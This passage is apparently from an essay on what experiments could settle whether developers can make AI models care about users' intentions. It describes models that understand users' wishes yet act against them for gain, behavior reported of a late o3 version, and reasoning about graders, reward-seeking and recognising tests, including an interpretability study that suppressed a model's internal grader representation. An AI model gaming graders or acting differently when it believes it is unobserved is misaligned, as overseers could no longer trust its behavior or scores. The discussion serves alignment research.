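The strongest evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view would be a fully trained model that states exactly what its users want before it acts, works against them whenever it expects to gain by it, and behaves the same when only their wishes change. The late version of o3 comes close, but it had no safety training. If a model still behaved this way after the best safety training anyone can devise, and the behavior kept returning after attempts to remove it, the pessimists could reasonably say that developers don't know how to make a model care about what people want.

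Their opponents need to show a model that does what its users intend even when it believes that the grader rewards something else and nobody is looking. The intention should also be unusual, so that the model can't be repeating a habit from training. For example, a user might want a program to stay slow for a reason she explains only once, while every test rewards speed. Sensible answers to moral questions wouldn't help their case, and neither would a low rate of cheating on tests that the model recognizes as tests.

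A pessimist can always reply that the model saw through the experiment. Researchers may be able to address this objection without having to deceive the model. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers found signals inside Claude Fable 5 that track how easily it could cheat in a given setting, along with reasoning about graders that it never wrote down. When the researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training score fell. The same intervention could be used to test a model's motives. If a model still kept its promises with that representation suppressed, it would have to be keeping them for some reason other than the grader. If it stopped keeping them, its earlier honesty would have been a way of earning a score.
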